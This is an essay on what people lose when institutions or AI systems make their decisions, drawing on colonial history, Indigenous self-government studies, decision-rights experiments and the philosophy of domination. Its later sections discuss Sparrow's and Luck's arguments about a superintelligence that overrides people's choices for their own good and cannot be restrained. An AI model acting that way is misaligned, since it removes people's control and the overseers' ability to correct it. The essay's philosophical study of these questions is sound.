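That December the UN General Assembly debated whether colonial rule could continue until peoples were ready to govern themselves. According to the United Nations' account, *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, Britain, Australia and New Zealand called colonialism a necessary transitional phase and said the test was what would best suit the interests of the peoples concerned. Australia argued that the people of eastern New Guinea, where the terrain made progress slow, would have had no immediate hope of self-government without its administration. Britain said that about 500 million people had left its rule since 1939, and that 14 of its remaining territories each had fewer than 100,000 inhabitants, who needed to think carefully about their future.

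The UN General Assembly rejected the argument that colonies had to be ready before they could become independent. Resolution 1514, which 43 African and Asian states sponsored, declares that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It passed by 89 votes to none, with Britain, Australia, the United States, Belgium, France, Portugal, Spain, South Africa and the Dominican Republic abstaining.

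The best reason for the rule is that a trustee judges whether the people are ready while controlling the schools and offices that would prepare them. Belgium could point to a shortage of Congolese administrators because it had barely trained any. Similarly, the town's council let its finance staff go and can now truthfully say that only the system can write a budget.

Unpreparedness still causes harm. The Congolese army mutinied within a week of independence, and the province of Katanga seceded soon afterwards. The resolution leaves the people who will suffer such harm to decide whether to accept it. But the Assembly voted 47 to 29 against a Soviet amendment calling for every colony to be independent by the end of 1961.

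Self-determination can also mean choosing to leave some decisions to others. The American representative said that Puerto Ricans had freely chosen association with the United States over independence, though Cuba's representative wanted the Assembly to recommend sovereignty for the island. By the same reasoning, a town's residents could vote to have an AI system write their budget. They would be delegating the decision as long as they could take it back in a later vote.

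### Community control in British Columbia

Canada governed its First Nations, the Indigenous peoples who are neither Inuit nor Métis, through a federal department that owed them certain benefits and ran much of their lives. Governments outlawed religious ceremonies, suppressed languages and took children from their parents, and many communities remained poor. From the 1980s, some communities took back more control than others, which let researchers compare them.

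*Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (Chandler and Lalonde, 1998) compares youth suicide across the 196 bands, or recognised communities, of British Columbia. Over five years, 97 people aged 15 to 24 in these bands killed themselves, an annual rate of 108 per 100,000, compared with 24 per 100,000 for all young people in the province. The study also recorded whether each band had any of six markers, most of them concerning the band's control over its own affairs.

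| Marker | Share of young people in bands that had it | Annual youth suicides per 100,000 with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 12.3% | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Early steps to claim traditional land | 64.3% | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Most pupils in band-run schools | 21.8% | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Some control of health services | 46.4% | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| A building for cultural use | 61.7% | 99.4 | 128.7 |
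| Control of police and fire services | 62.1% | 99.0 | 123.7 |

Bands with none of the markers had a youth suicide rate of 137.5, and those with all six had no youth suicides. The school figures need some caution, because the two rates imply a 39% reduction but the paper reports 52%.

Chandler and Lalonde explain the pattern by young people's sense of identity. In their earlier interviews, more than four in five suicidal adolescents could give no reason for thinking of themselves as the same person over time, while other adolescents always could. They argue that someone who loses this connection to her own future has less reason to protect it, and that a community that maintains its culture helps young people keep the connection. On this view, control of a clinic or a school matters as a sign that a community is securing its past and future. The data also fit the reading offered in *Cultural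 continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations*, that the markers may partly measure local administrative autonomy.

A more serious difficulty is that the rate for self-governing bands rests on about two deaths among 2,201 young people. At the rate found elsewhere, there would have been about 13. If the deaths were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 6,000 times. But youth suicides often come in clusters, and one cluster of five more deaths would have raised the rate from 18 to about 64.

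Chandler and Lalonde also stress that 111 of the 196 bands, or 57%, had no known suicides. But if the 97 deaths had fallen by chance alone across bands of equal size and risk, about 61% would have had none. The 29 tribal councils into which the bands are grouped provide better evidence. Six had no youth suicides, when only about one would be expected to have none if the councils had been equal in size and risk.

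Chandler and Lalonde repeated their study for 1993 to 2000. In *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, they report that all six markers were again associated with lower suicide rates, as were two new ones, a majority of women on the band council and local control of child and family services. Differences in poverty did not explain the pattern, since the correlation between suicide and a rough index of socioeconomic status was only 0.11. But nearly all the communities were poor, so the result is weak evidence of what a secure income would do.

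Every self-governing community also had other markers, and all but two had at least five of them. Nobody can therefore separate the effect of self-government from that of the other markers. The influence could also run the other way, because a community with less distress and steadier leaders is better able to win control from a government. Comparing each band before and after it took over its services would be a stronger test.

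Independent research supports the cultural part of the argument more than the part about control. *Suicide rates for young Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people* (Gibson, Stuart and colleagues, 2021) covers 127 suicides among people aged 10 to 19 in Queensland, Australia. The annual rate was 26 per 100,000 in areas where Indigenous residents took less part in cultural and community life, and 14 per 100,000 where they took more part. The rate was also much higher where more people reported discrimination. Gibson and colleagues could not test the effect of self-government because Australian communities have so little of it.

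### Greenland before and after home rule

Greenland in the 1960s may resemble the town more closely than any of these cases. Denmark had ended Greenland's colonial status in 1953, made Greenlanders citizens and given them two seats in its parliament. It paid for housing, hospitals and schools, while officials in Copenhagen did most of the planning. Many families moved from small settlements into apartment blocks in the towns.

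*Accentuation of suicides but not homicides with rising latitudes of Greenland* reports that suicide, which had been very rare in Greenland, rose steeply during the 1970s, most of all among the young. It is hard to tell how much losing control over decisions contributed to this rise, because work, housing and family life were all changing at once and Greenlanders did not have equal rights in practice. Under a rule introduced in 1964, public employees born in Greenland earned less than Danes in the same jobs. Doctors also fitted thousands of women and girls with contraceptive coils, often without their consent.

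Greenland gained home rule in 1979, but its suicide rate stayed high. Seidler, Tolstrup and colleagues (2023) found in *Time trends and geographical patterns in suicide among Greenland Inuit* that the rate peaked at 120 per 100,000 in the 1980s and later fell to 81.3. *Beyond geopolitics* (2026) puts the age-standardised rate at 71.3, almost ten times Denmark's. Self-government was evidently not enough to undo the damage within a generation or two. It may also have only moved decisions from Copenhagen to Greenland's capital, leaving distant settlements with little more say over their own schools than before.

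### Tribes that took over their forests

Control can affect income as well as health. The sociologist Stephen Cornell and the economist Joseph Kalt helped found the Harvard Project on American Indian Economic Development in 1987. The project has studied why some reservations in the United States prospered while others with similar resources stayed poor. The federal Bureau of Indian Affairs had long managed tribal land and money as a trustee. A 1975 law let tribes take over many of the bureau's programmes.

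Forestry gave the project an unusually clean comparison because the trees and their owners stayed the same while the managers changed. Matthew Krepps studied 75 tribes with timber and found that as forestry jobs moved from the bureau to the tribes, productivity rose and the timber sold for higher prices. A plausible reason is that tribes lost money on bad sales, while federal foresters earned the same salary whatever the timber sold for. Tribes that were already well run may have taken over sooner, which would exaggerate the benefit.

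Cornell and Kalt concluded that tribal self-rule was necessary for lasting economic growth but far from sufficient. Tribes also needed capable institutions, such as courts that politicians could not control, and a form of government that their people regarded as legitimate. The White Mountain Apache and the Oglala Sioux had similar constitutions with strong central leadership, which suited Apache political traditions but clashed with those of the Sioux, and the Apache economy did much better.

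Krepps's result makes it harder to find a historical case like the town's. People who lost control of their forests also lost some of the income from them, much as Stanev lost decent housing along with the power to choose where he lived. Few of these cases involved people who lost control over decisions but were provided for as well as before. They are therefore stronger evidence that promises to keep providing for people tend to fail than that people suffer when those promises are kept. If a budget system really did spend the town's money better than its councillors, the link Krepps found between losing control and losing income would not hold there, and any complaint from residents would have to rest on something other than income.

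## What do well-provided people lose when they stop deciding?

Suppose nothing goes wrong in Marta's town. Her income will always arrive every month, the clinic chooses better treatments than its patients would, and the budget system spends the town's money better than the councillors did. If the residents have lost anything, it must be because they no longer make these decisions.

### Results, expression and competence

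In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave three reasons for wanting what happens to depend on one's own choices:

- Results: a person often knows best what will suit her, as a diner does when she orders her own meal.
- Expression: some things matter to a person partly because they reflect her own taste and judgement. Scanlon wanted to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures, even if a decorator or a talented graduate student would do it better.
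- Competence: where adults normally decide something for themselves, taking the decision away from one of them suggests that she isn't up to it.

An accurate AI system weakens the argument that people should decide for themselves because they get better results. If it can predict better than Marta which treatment she will be glad of in five years, she has a reason to let it choose. But choosing can improve results by making people try harder. *Bias-Self-Management and the Role of Autonomy in Motivating*, a 2019 workshop paper, reports that autonomy raised people's performance beyond the benefit of letting them choose tasks that suited them. If choosing physiotherapy herself would make Marta do her exercises more faithfully, the clinic could get a worse result by choosing it for her.

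Self-expression matters much more in some decisions than in others. If a system designed a garden to Marta's taste, she might like it more than one she had planned, but she would express little of herself through it. By contrast, she has nothing to express through the dose of her anaesthetic.

The argument that taking a decision away from people demeans them by implying they are incompetent depends on custom. A woman whose parents choose her husband has more reason to feel demeaned if all her friends choose their own. If the clinic plans treatment for all 10,000 residents, it singles nobody out. They might still resent the implication that none of them can be trusted to decide, but people don't usually feel insulted when a calculator does their long division.

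### Getting what you want without doing anything

Sen separated a person's well-being from her agency, which covers all the goals she has reason to pursue, including those that don't improve her well-being. Someone who campaigns for her country's independence may become poorer and more tired as a result, but still succeed at what she most wants to do.

In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), he added that a person's goal can come about with or without their own efforts. Suppose a resident has campaigned for years to reopen the library, and the budget system then reopens it for reasons unrelated to her campaign. If she only wanted children to have books, she has everything she wanted. If she also wanted to help bring this about for the town, the system's decision has taken away her chance. A survey of the residents' health, income and happiness would probably not detect this loss.

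Danaher, who described the threat of algocracy, feared that such losses would become widespread. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019), he used the philosophical distinction between moral patients, whose interests count and whom others can help or harm, and moral agents, who act and answer for what they do. Most adults are both. He argued that as machines do more, people will become less able and less willing to act as responsible agents, until they are mainly patients. The town's residents would be patients whom the systems treat extremely well. Danaher thought this would matter for societies as well as individuals, because liberal democracies presuppose citizens who can run their own lives.

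As part of his argument, he predicts what happens to people's abilities and motivation. Philosophers made similar predictions long before computers existed.

### What passivity does to people

John Stuart Mill argued against rule by a benevolent despot in the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He defended colonial rule, but he thought despotism would ruin a people capable of governing themselves. For the sake of argument, he imagined a despot who sees everything that happens in the country, appoints honest officials, and makes good laws and fair taxes. He then asked, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?"

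He expected them to become passive. Most people take the trouble to think about a subject only if their thinking might have some effect, so those with no influence over public affairs would stop learning about them. A few scholars would carry on because they enjoy study, and the officials would keep their practical skills. Everyone else's sympathies would narrow too, since people who have nothing to do for their country stop caring about it.

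Mill also doubted that a good despot could avoid this by allowing free debate. Debate would produce public opinion that sometimes opposed him. He would then have to give up absolute power by yielding to it, or suppress it and no longer be a good despot.

Alexis de Tocqueville had described a gentler version in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). He imagined a state that looks after people's safety, foresees their needs, helps them enjoy themselves and manages their most important business. He wondered what was left for it to do except "to spare them all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living". The citizens may even elect this state, leaving their dependence just long enough to choose a master. Tocqueville doubted that people who had given up managing their own affairs could choose good leaders, so he would not have expected much from the town's council elections.

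Tocqueville thought that losing small decisions did more damage than losing great ones, because people face small ones every day. By small decisions he meant local matters with practical consequences, so he does not contradict Raz's point about the man in the pit, whose only decisions were trifles. A man who takes no interest in affairs of state will quickly take one in a plan to run a road past his land, and he will have to deal with his neighbours about it.

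Some evidence suggests that making public decisions turns people into more active citizens. In *The Jury and Democracy* (2010), John Gastil and colleagues compared Americans' voting records before and after jury service. Among people who had rarely voted, those who deliberated in a criminal trial became more likely to vote than those who reported for service but never deliberated. Both groups had answered the summons, so the difference is unlikely to come only from who turns up. This finding supports Mill's claim that deciding leads people to take part, although voting more often is a modest change in character.

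Martha Minow, a law professor at Harvard, sees the same passivity in people's use of AI. In *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges* (2026), she argues that autocrats and generative AI both lead people to defer. Autocrats use threats, inducements and propaganda, while AI products answer quickly and confidently, flatter their users and draw on personal information about them. One of her examples is Spotify, which recommends songs similar to those a listener has already played. Listeners may come to feel that the app knows their taste better than they do, while it also shapes their taste by choosing what they hear. She sees a similar risk when lawyers and judges defer to AI on questions of legal authority. In *Reclaiming human freedom in an age of rising authoritarianism and artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, she warns that dependence on corporate AI systems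 could weaken critical thinking, judgement and resistance to unjust authority.

Minow blames this on companies that design products to keep people dependent because dependence is profitable. She doesn't think the technology makes it inevitable. If she is right, a public system that gains nothing from holding residents' attention might do less harm.

Her comparison conflates deferring to others with losing the ability to judge. Someone who keeps quiet under a dictator may think as clearly as ever, and a listener who lets Spotify choose can still put on a record. Researchers can detect a lost ability only by taking the help away and seeing how people manage. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) did roughly this at four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients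 before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. The result is still worrying for a skill that doctors practise all the time, but it concerns only one skill, whereas Mill feared that people would lose the general habit of judging for themselves.

### Putting a price on a decision

Experiments can show whether people want to decide even when deciding gets them nothing else. But someone may also refuse to hand over a decision because she distrusts the person who would make it, dislikes risk or overrates her own ability. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) introduced a method for separating the wish to decide from these other motives in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) used the method in France and Japan, and explain it with an example in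 *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*.

A player called the principal has the right to run a risky project and can pass that right to another player, the agent. Whoever runs the project chooses one of two versions and pays for a chance of success. A 50% chance costs 25 points and a 40% chance costs 16. If the project succeeds, the principal gets 220 points from the version she prefers and 190 from the version the agent prefers. If it fails, she gets 100.

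She first says that if she keeps control, she will run her preferred version with a 50% chance of success. She also says she will hand over control only if the agent has chosen at least a 40% chance of success. She doesn't know what the agent has chosen, so it is in her interest to name the minimum at which keeping control and handing it over seem equally good to her.

Her answers define two lotteries:

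- Keeping control gives her a 50% chance of 195 points (220 minus the cost of 25), and otherwise 75 points (100 minus 25).
- Handing over at her minimum gives her a 40% chance of 190 points, and otherwise 100. The agent pays the cost.

Later in the session, the researchers show her both lotteries among many others, without telling her where they came from. For each one, she states the smallest guaranteed payment she would accept instead of playing. The computer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she receives it. Otherwise, she plays the lottery. She therefore does best by answering honestly.

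Suppose she asks for 140 points in place of the control lottery and 160 in place of the delegation lottery. When she was making decisions, she treated the two as equally good. Now that nobody is deciding anything, she values the control lottery 20 points less than the delegation lottery. Holding the decision must therefore have been worth 20 points to her, or about 14% of the value she put on the control lottery. Her attitude to risk and her concern for the other player can't explain the difference, because the payoffs are the same in both parts.

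In the original experiment, the average premium was 16.7%. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated it in Cologne with the original instructions and got 17.0%. FORRT's register of replications, in an entry also titled *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, lists a later version of their study as a successful replication. Ferreira and colleagues, who calculated the premium slightly differently, found premiums of 13% to 25%, and 89% of their principals had a positive average premium.

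Buffat and colleagues also tested pairs of people who had to agree on every choice. The pairs' premium averaged 17.6%, much the same as for individuals. But it averaged 8.6% in the 21 pairs where neither member reported feeling excluded or giving up, and 38.7% in the nine where at least one did. Nine pairs are too few to settle much, but if the pattern holds for larger groups, a town council that works well together might hand over its decisions more readily than one that quarrels.

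### Wanting to do it yourself

People might want control because they dislike being subject to somebody else's decision, enjoy power over others, or want to carry out their own decisions. Ferreira and colleagues call these motives independence, power and self-reliance. To separate the motives, they replaced the agent with a computer program for some principals. No other person was involved in those cases, so neither independence from people nor power over them could explain a premium on control.

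The premium remained, at about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan, and self-reliance was the only motive with a significant positive effect in either country. The Japanese premium was about 19 points when the agent was a person, so principals there seem to have been more reluctant to delegate to a program than to a person. In Scanlon's terms, these results fit expression better than competence, since no other person would have taken over the decision. Choosing a probability of success seems to express little about a person, but it may be enough to express her wish to carry out her own plan.

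The program chose its chance of success at random and always ran the version that paid it more, so this was not a test of a capable AI system. The sums were also small, with 37 points worth about 90 euro cents.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used quizzes to study this question. Participants previewed questions that they or a partner would later answer, and estimated each person's chance of being right. They then repeatedly chose whether to bet on their own answer or their partner's, winning $20 if it was correct. Suppose someone gives herself a 55% chance and her partner 65%. Betting on herself is worth $11 on average and betting on him $13, so she gives up $2 by choosing herself. Overconfidence can't explain this choice, because the calculation uses her own estimates.

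Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of choices, compared with the 56.4% expected if they had cared only about money. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets, but individuals differed widely. In the 2012 draft of *The Control Premium*, which has slightly different overall figures, the most common premium was zero. More than a quarter of participants had a positive premium, and some would pay to avoid relying on themselves.

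These experiments show that many people want to decide, but not that deciding is good for them. Buffat and colleagues regard the premium as a source of inefficiency because a firm may lose money if its managers hold on to decisions. That makes sense for a firm, but a person deciding about her own life isn't responsible for shareholders' money. Owens and colleagues note that losing money through mistaken beliefs clearly makes people worse off, while knowingly giving it up for control may not.

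A clinic that offered Marta treatment more than 17% better might still not compensate her for losing control. The 17% figure comes from participants who priced one small gamble at a time and knew they would make other decisions that day. Someone might give up one Saturday for a small payment but refuse any amount to give up every Saturday. No experiment has asked people to put a price on permanently handing over the important decisions in their lives.

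### Being heard without controlling the result

Perhaps people mainly want to be heard. The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker made this testable in *Procedural Justice* (1975) by separating control over the process from control over the decision. In a trial, each side controls the process when it presents evidence, while the judge controls the decision. People tended to consider a procedure fairer when the parties controlled the presentation of their case.

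Having a say can make a procedure seem fairer even when it can't change the outcome, so the chance to win by presenting a case well may not fully explain why people value it. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) had an experimenter set students a work goal. Some students could give their opinion beforehand, others only after the goal was fixed, and a third group had no say. Those who spoke beforehand found the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the goal still thought it fairer than did those who had no say.

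People value being heard partly for its own sake. In a 1987 study of Chicago residents who had dealt with the police or courts, Tom Tyler found that speaking improved their view of the procedure even when it didn't influence the outcome, but only if they believed the officials had considered what they said. Other researchers have found that being heard can increase resentment if people keep getting results they think are unfair.

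Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) extended this research to AI in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. Participants read about cases in which a human or an AI judge ruled with or without a hearing. They generally thought the human judge was fairer. A hearing and an understandable decision made the AI judge seem fairer, and an AI judge that held a hearing could seem about as fair as a human judge who did not. Participants were reacting to written scenarios, and people who had lost their own cases might judge differently.

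A little influence can also make people much more willing to accept an algorithm. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), whose participants avoided algorithms that predicted far better than they could, unless they could slightly alter the result. They may have been content with so little influence because they wanted some part in the prediction.

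This would make it easy to satisfy the town's residents without giving them any jurisdiction. The clinic could interview Marta for an hour about physiotherapy, thank her, explain its reasons clearly and give her the plan it had already made. She might well leave happier than a patient who got what she wanted by filling in a form.

### What a welfarist would say

A welfarist might reply that if the interview leaves Marta happy and the operation goes well, there is nothing left to complain about. Welfarists think that only well-being ultimately matters, so deciding matters only to the extent that it makes someone's life go better for her. Some think well-being consists of good experiences, and others think it consists of satisfied preferences.

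Deciding seems to affect how people feel, at least in places that provide for most of their needs. In the 1970s, Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin studied 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. The director told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, let them choose a plant to look after, and asked which night they wanted to see a film. He told those on the other floor that the staff would take care of them. They were given plants that the nurses watered, and the staff chose their film night. The first group became happier and more active. After 18 months, 7 of its 47 members had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the other floor. A difference in deaths that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the two floors may have differed in other ways.

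Richard Schulz (1976) arranged for students to visit people in a retirement home. Some residents chose when the visits took place and how long they lasted, while others only knew the times in advance. Both groups did better than residents who got surprise visits or none, but those who chose did no better than those who only knew the times. Much of what people like about control may therefore come from predictability, which a reliable AI system could provide without letting them decide anything. A follow-up found that the residents who had benefited declined after the visits stopped, so giving people control and then taking it away may be worse than never giving it.

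If experience is all that counts, a convincing imitation of choice is as good as a real one. The clinic could show Marta two buttons that both led to the plan it had already picked, and she would feel just as much in charge. Most people would object to this if they found out. A welfarist who cares only about experience can answer that the discovery would upset them, and that the clinic would do no harm if nobody ever found out.

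Those who care about satisfied preferences have a better answer. Marta wants a real choice, and the buttons don't give her one, even if she never finds out. They can give her wish to decide as much weight as she does. But then deciding matters only as long as people want to decide. A child who grows up in the town may never have chosen anything important and may see no reason to start. If only preferences count, she has lost nothing. Mill would think she has lost the most, because the arrangement has kept her from becoming someone who would miss making her own choices.

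Every generation loses abilities its grandparents valued, and few people now regret that they can't plough a field. Mill can answer this objection only if judging for oneself is part of a good life even for people who don't want to do it. That view is respectable, but it is hard to press on an adult who has thought about it and would rather leave her decisions to somebody else.

### People who would rather not decide

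Some people have good reasons to prefer leaving a decision to others. For *Tragic Choices* (2009), Botti, Orfali and Iyengar interviewed French and American parents whose babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents, who had made the decision themselves, were more troubled by guilt and doubt than the French parents, whose doctors had made it. In related experiments, participants who imagined such a decision felt worse when they made it themselves, but still didn't want to give it up.

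People's wishes about deciding also change when a decision becomes real. In a Canadian study published in 1992, Degner and Sloan found that 64% of the members of the public they surveyed thought they would want to choose their own treatment if they had cancer, while 59% of newly diagnosed patients wanted their doctors to choose. Illness may have made the patients less able to decide, or given them a better idea of what deciding would involve. Attitudes to doctors have changed since then, but the gap is a reason not to assume that healthy people know how much control they will want when they are ill.

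Neither study supports taking decisions away from everyone. A patient who asks her doctor to choose is delegating, and can change her mind next week. If the town let residents hand over whatever decisions they liked and take them back later, those who dread deciding would get relief and the others would keep their choices. Residents would lose something only if delegating gradually became the only option.

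### Play, friendship and craft

Even if it did, residents might still have plenty to decide. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a utopia in which machines do all useful work and people's problems have disappeared. He thought people there would play games, which he defined as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A machine can't take over a game the way it takes over a job, because the point is for the player to overcome the obstacles. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades, and people still play chess with each other. Danaher argued in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that people could flourish through games and virtual worlds after machines took over most work, despite his fear that they would become mere patients.

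Friendship and craft may be better candidates than games. An agent can remind Marta of a friend's birthday, but if it decides when to forgive him and what to say, the friendship hardly seems hers. Her choices about friends also shape the rest of her life, so Raz's complaint about trifles doesn't apply. If she makes furniture or plans a garden, she can decide every part of it herself. A retired person who spends her days this way doesn't obviously have a worse life than one who sits on the council.

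Mill would still find concern for strangers lacking. People choose their friends and fellow players, but a juror or councillor has to think about people she may not like. Clubs could supply some of this concern, since even a chess club has to keep accounts and has members who disagree about money.

These pursuits also depend on decisions made elsewhere. Marta can plan her whole garden, but the treatment for her hip affects whether she can kneel in it. The clinic's system might well choose an operation that keeps her gardening for another ten years. If she would rather give up the garden than have the operation, her freedom to choose the plants doesn't help her get physiotherapy instead.

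## Is it wrong to be ruled by a benevolent AI?

Some philosophers think that a ruler whom people cannot control wrongs them, however well it governs, much as a neighbour would wrong Marta if he dug up her garden while she was in hospital and planted a better one. He would have wronged her even if she came to prefer the new garden. If a flood had washed the garden away instead, she would have lost it without anyone wronging her.

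### Power to interfere at will

Pettit's view that free people must not depend on anybody's favour is part of a wider theory of domination, which he restates in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). An agent interferes with a choice if it removes an option, replaces one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresents one, or credibly threatens to do any of these. It dominates the choice if it can interfere more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. Pettit's oil-rich ruler therefore dominates his subjects even while he treats them generously.

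Domination is most objectionable when it affects what Pettit calls basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for a good life in a particular society, such as managing one's own affairs, moving house and associating with others. He thinks the law should protect everyone's basic liberties equally, and well enough for people to pass the "eyeball test", meaning they can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. Passing the test doesn't require complete protection, since the risk of losing friends may be enough to restrain a rich neighbour.

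A person can be dominated without knowing it, but the agent dominating them must know that it has the power to interfere, because otherwise it isn't really able to. Pettit also excludes cases where somebody might gain such power only in future, so a superintelligence that engineers might build one day does not dominate Marta now. The clinic may already dominate her, since it can remove physiotherapy from her options whenever it likes.

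### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that once computers had control, people might survive only at their sufferance, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Researchers have since tried to work out how to make a superintelligence friendly to people. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a friendly one would still make people unfree. His argument has four steps:

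1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nothing can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, which means without their being able to control it.
3. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
4. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The first two steps come from Pettit, and Sparrow mainly defends the third. He argues that a friendly AI that interfered only in people's interests would be like a benevolent dictator, who is still a dictator because his subjects' freedom would vanish if he changed his mind. Sparrow thinks it would not be enough for the AI to ask people what they wanted before it acted, because power is compatible with freedom only if people can stop its use when they find the reasons for it unconvincing. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but people who worry about superintelligence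 usually assume it could defeat any attempt to restrain it.

Sparrow argues that people would be at the mercy of an AI that could harm them whenever it wanted to, even if it never wanted to. He accepts that an AI designed to be incapable of wanting to act against human interests would leave people free, but he doubts that anyone could build one. Such an AI would also be unable to correct its designers' mistake if they had misunderstood those interests.

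He concedes too much here. An AI that could never act against Marta's interests might still insist on the operation, if surgery really was better for her than physiotherapy. Pettit calls this paternalism and counts it as domination, because the ruler acts on its own view of her interests rather than her own view of them.

The third step also assumes that nobody can restrain the machine. The residents could still switch off their budget system, but they would be left with nobody who can write a budget.

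The conclusion is too strong as well. The first three steps give people a reason not to want a friendly superintelligence, but people might have better reasons to want one, such as cures for diseases. Sparrow allows that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances. But he thinks they should recognise that prospect as a threat rather than a promise, and that anyone who takes it seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

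### A good God

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) tests the argument by putting God in the place of the superintelligence. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, meaning that nothing irrational influences God's choices. Swinburne argues that such a being must also be perfectly good, because it always knows the best action and has no reason to choose another.

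Luck finds that Sparrow's reasons apply equally to God. People could not control a well-meaning God, overthrow one who consulted them, or look one in the eye as an equal. Anyone who hopes God exists, believer or not, therefore has to reject a step in Sparrow's argument.

Luck suggests rejecting the first step. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its life of luxury. If its AI cannot act against human interests, humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life, but if the AI can, it stops the attack. Luck prefers the second future, even though the AI dominates people in it. He concludes that people should want "optimal" rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much as they can have while still letting a wise agent step in when that is right. Such an agent would treat the loss of freedom as a reason against stepping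 in, so it would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

The comparison with God is a weaker objection to Sparrow than Luck suggests. Someone can hope that God exists and accept that people would be less free as a result, just as someone can want a job and dislike having a boss. In addition, Swinburne's God cannot want to do wrong, whereas people could trust an AI only as far as they trusted its training and testing. Luck himself is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

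Luck's story about the aliens gives a good reason for something to have the power to stop people from harming others, but it doesn't justify letting an AI choose Marta's treatment, since physiotherapy would harm nobody else. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that children would lose care and intimacy if parents had no power to dominate them. He recognises that adults are not vulnerable in the same way. Children also grow out of their parents' power, while Marta would live under the AI's power for the rest of her life.

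Sparrow and Luck agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both think a friendly superintelligence would reduce people's freedom, and accept that the loss could sometimes be worth it.

### Can software dominate anyone?

A flood can ruin Marta's garden but cannot dominate her, because it has no will. If AI systems have no will either, automating a decision could make people freer. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue this in *Rule by Automation*. They object to the discretion of officials. For example, a police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has some power over everyone he meets, even if the law that allows this is democratic. A claimant in the town may feel she has to be pleasant to the benefits officer, but she would have no reason to flatter a program that applies a fixed rule.

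People can still use software to dominate others. Sparks and Jayaram describe a bank whose lending software serves the bankers' interests and makes decisions that customers cannot contest. *Digital Domination* (2025) makes a similar complaint about advertising and social media algorithms, which people have little power over and which can influence them subconsciously. Sparks and Jayaram think that automation would reduce domination if the people's representatives adopted the system, citizens could contest its decisions, and it considered only factors that everyone could accept. The town's budget system meets the first condition, since the elected council bought it, but fails the second because voting against a draft changes nothing.

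They make an exception for highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will. Pettit's definition of an agent suggests which systems would qualify. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. Groups of people can meet this definition, whether they make new plans as dangers arise, like a local council, or have a ready plan for each of a few emergencies, like a team of lifeguards. Pettit thinks even the lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who could enter the water.

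A budget system that makes a new plan each year seems to meet the definition too. If a council can dominate people without having feelings of its own, it would be odd to exempt a superintelligence for lacking them. But Pettit's requirement that an agent know its own power would exclude simpler software, such as a program that adds up points on a disability claim and has no representation of what it could do to the claimant. An AI that can predict how people will respond to its decisions, and what they could do to stop it, comes much closer to meeting that requirement.

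Some republicans think people can be dominated without a dominator. In an example from Dorothea Gädeke, which Sparks and Jayaram discuss, a gunman waits in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower anyone, but the law would punish him only for attacking a man, so only women are dominated there. On this view, the residents could complain about rules that treat them as unfit to write a budget, whether or not the software has a will.

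The residents would still need someone to complain to. Pettit thinks a complaint about domination can go to whoever is able to put things right, even if nobody is to blame. They could therefore take their complaint to the council, which bought the systems and could hire finance staff again.

### Nobody above her

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that people's deepest political complaint is about having to stand below another person in a social hierarchy. He doubts that domination is the main problem. Someone may stand above Marta because he has more power, or because others respect him more for no good reason. Kolodny thinks only individual humans can be superior to her in this way. He considers it a category mistake to say that she ranks below a corporation or a state, though she may rank below the officials who run it.

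The complaint would therefore not apply to an AI that ruled everyone equally and that no person controlled. Kolodny has even written favourably of inherited laws because the dead who made them are nobody's social superiors. A lottery is similarly acceptable because everyone who enters has equally little influence over the result. Sparks and Jayaram extend this reasoning to automated systems. By Kolodny's standard, a budget that nobody could influence might be better than one that a few councillors controlled.

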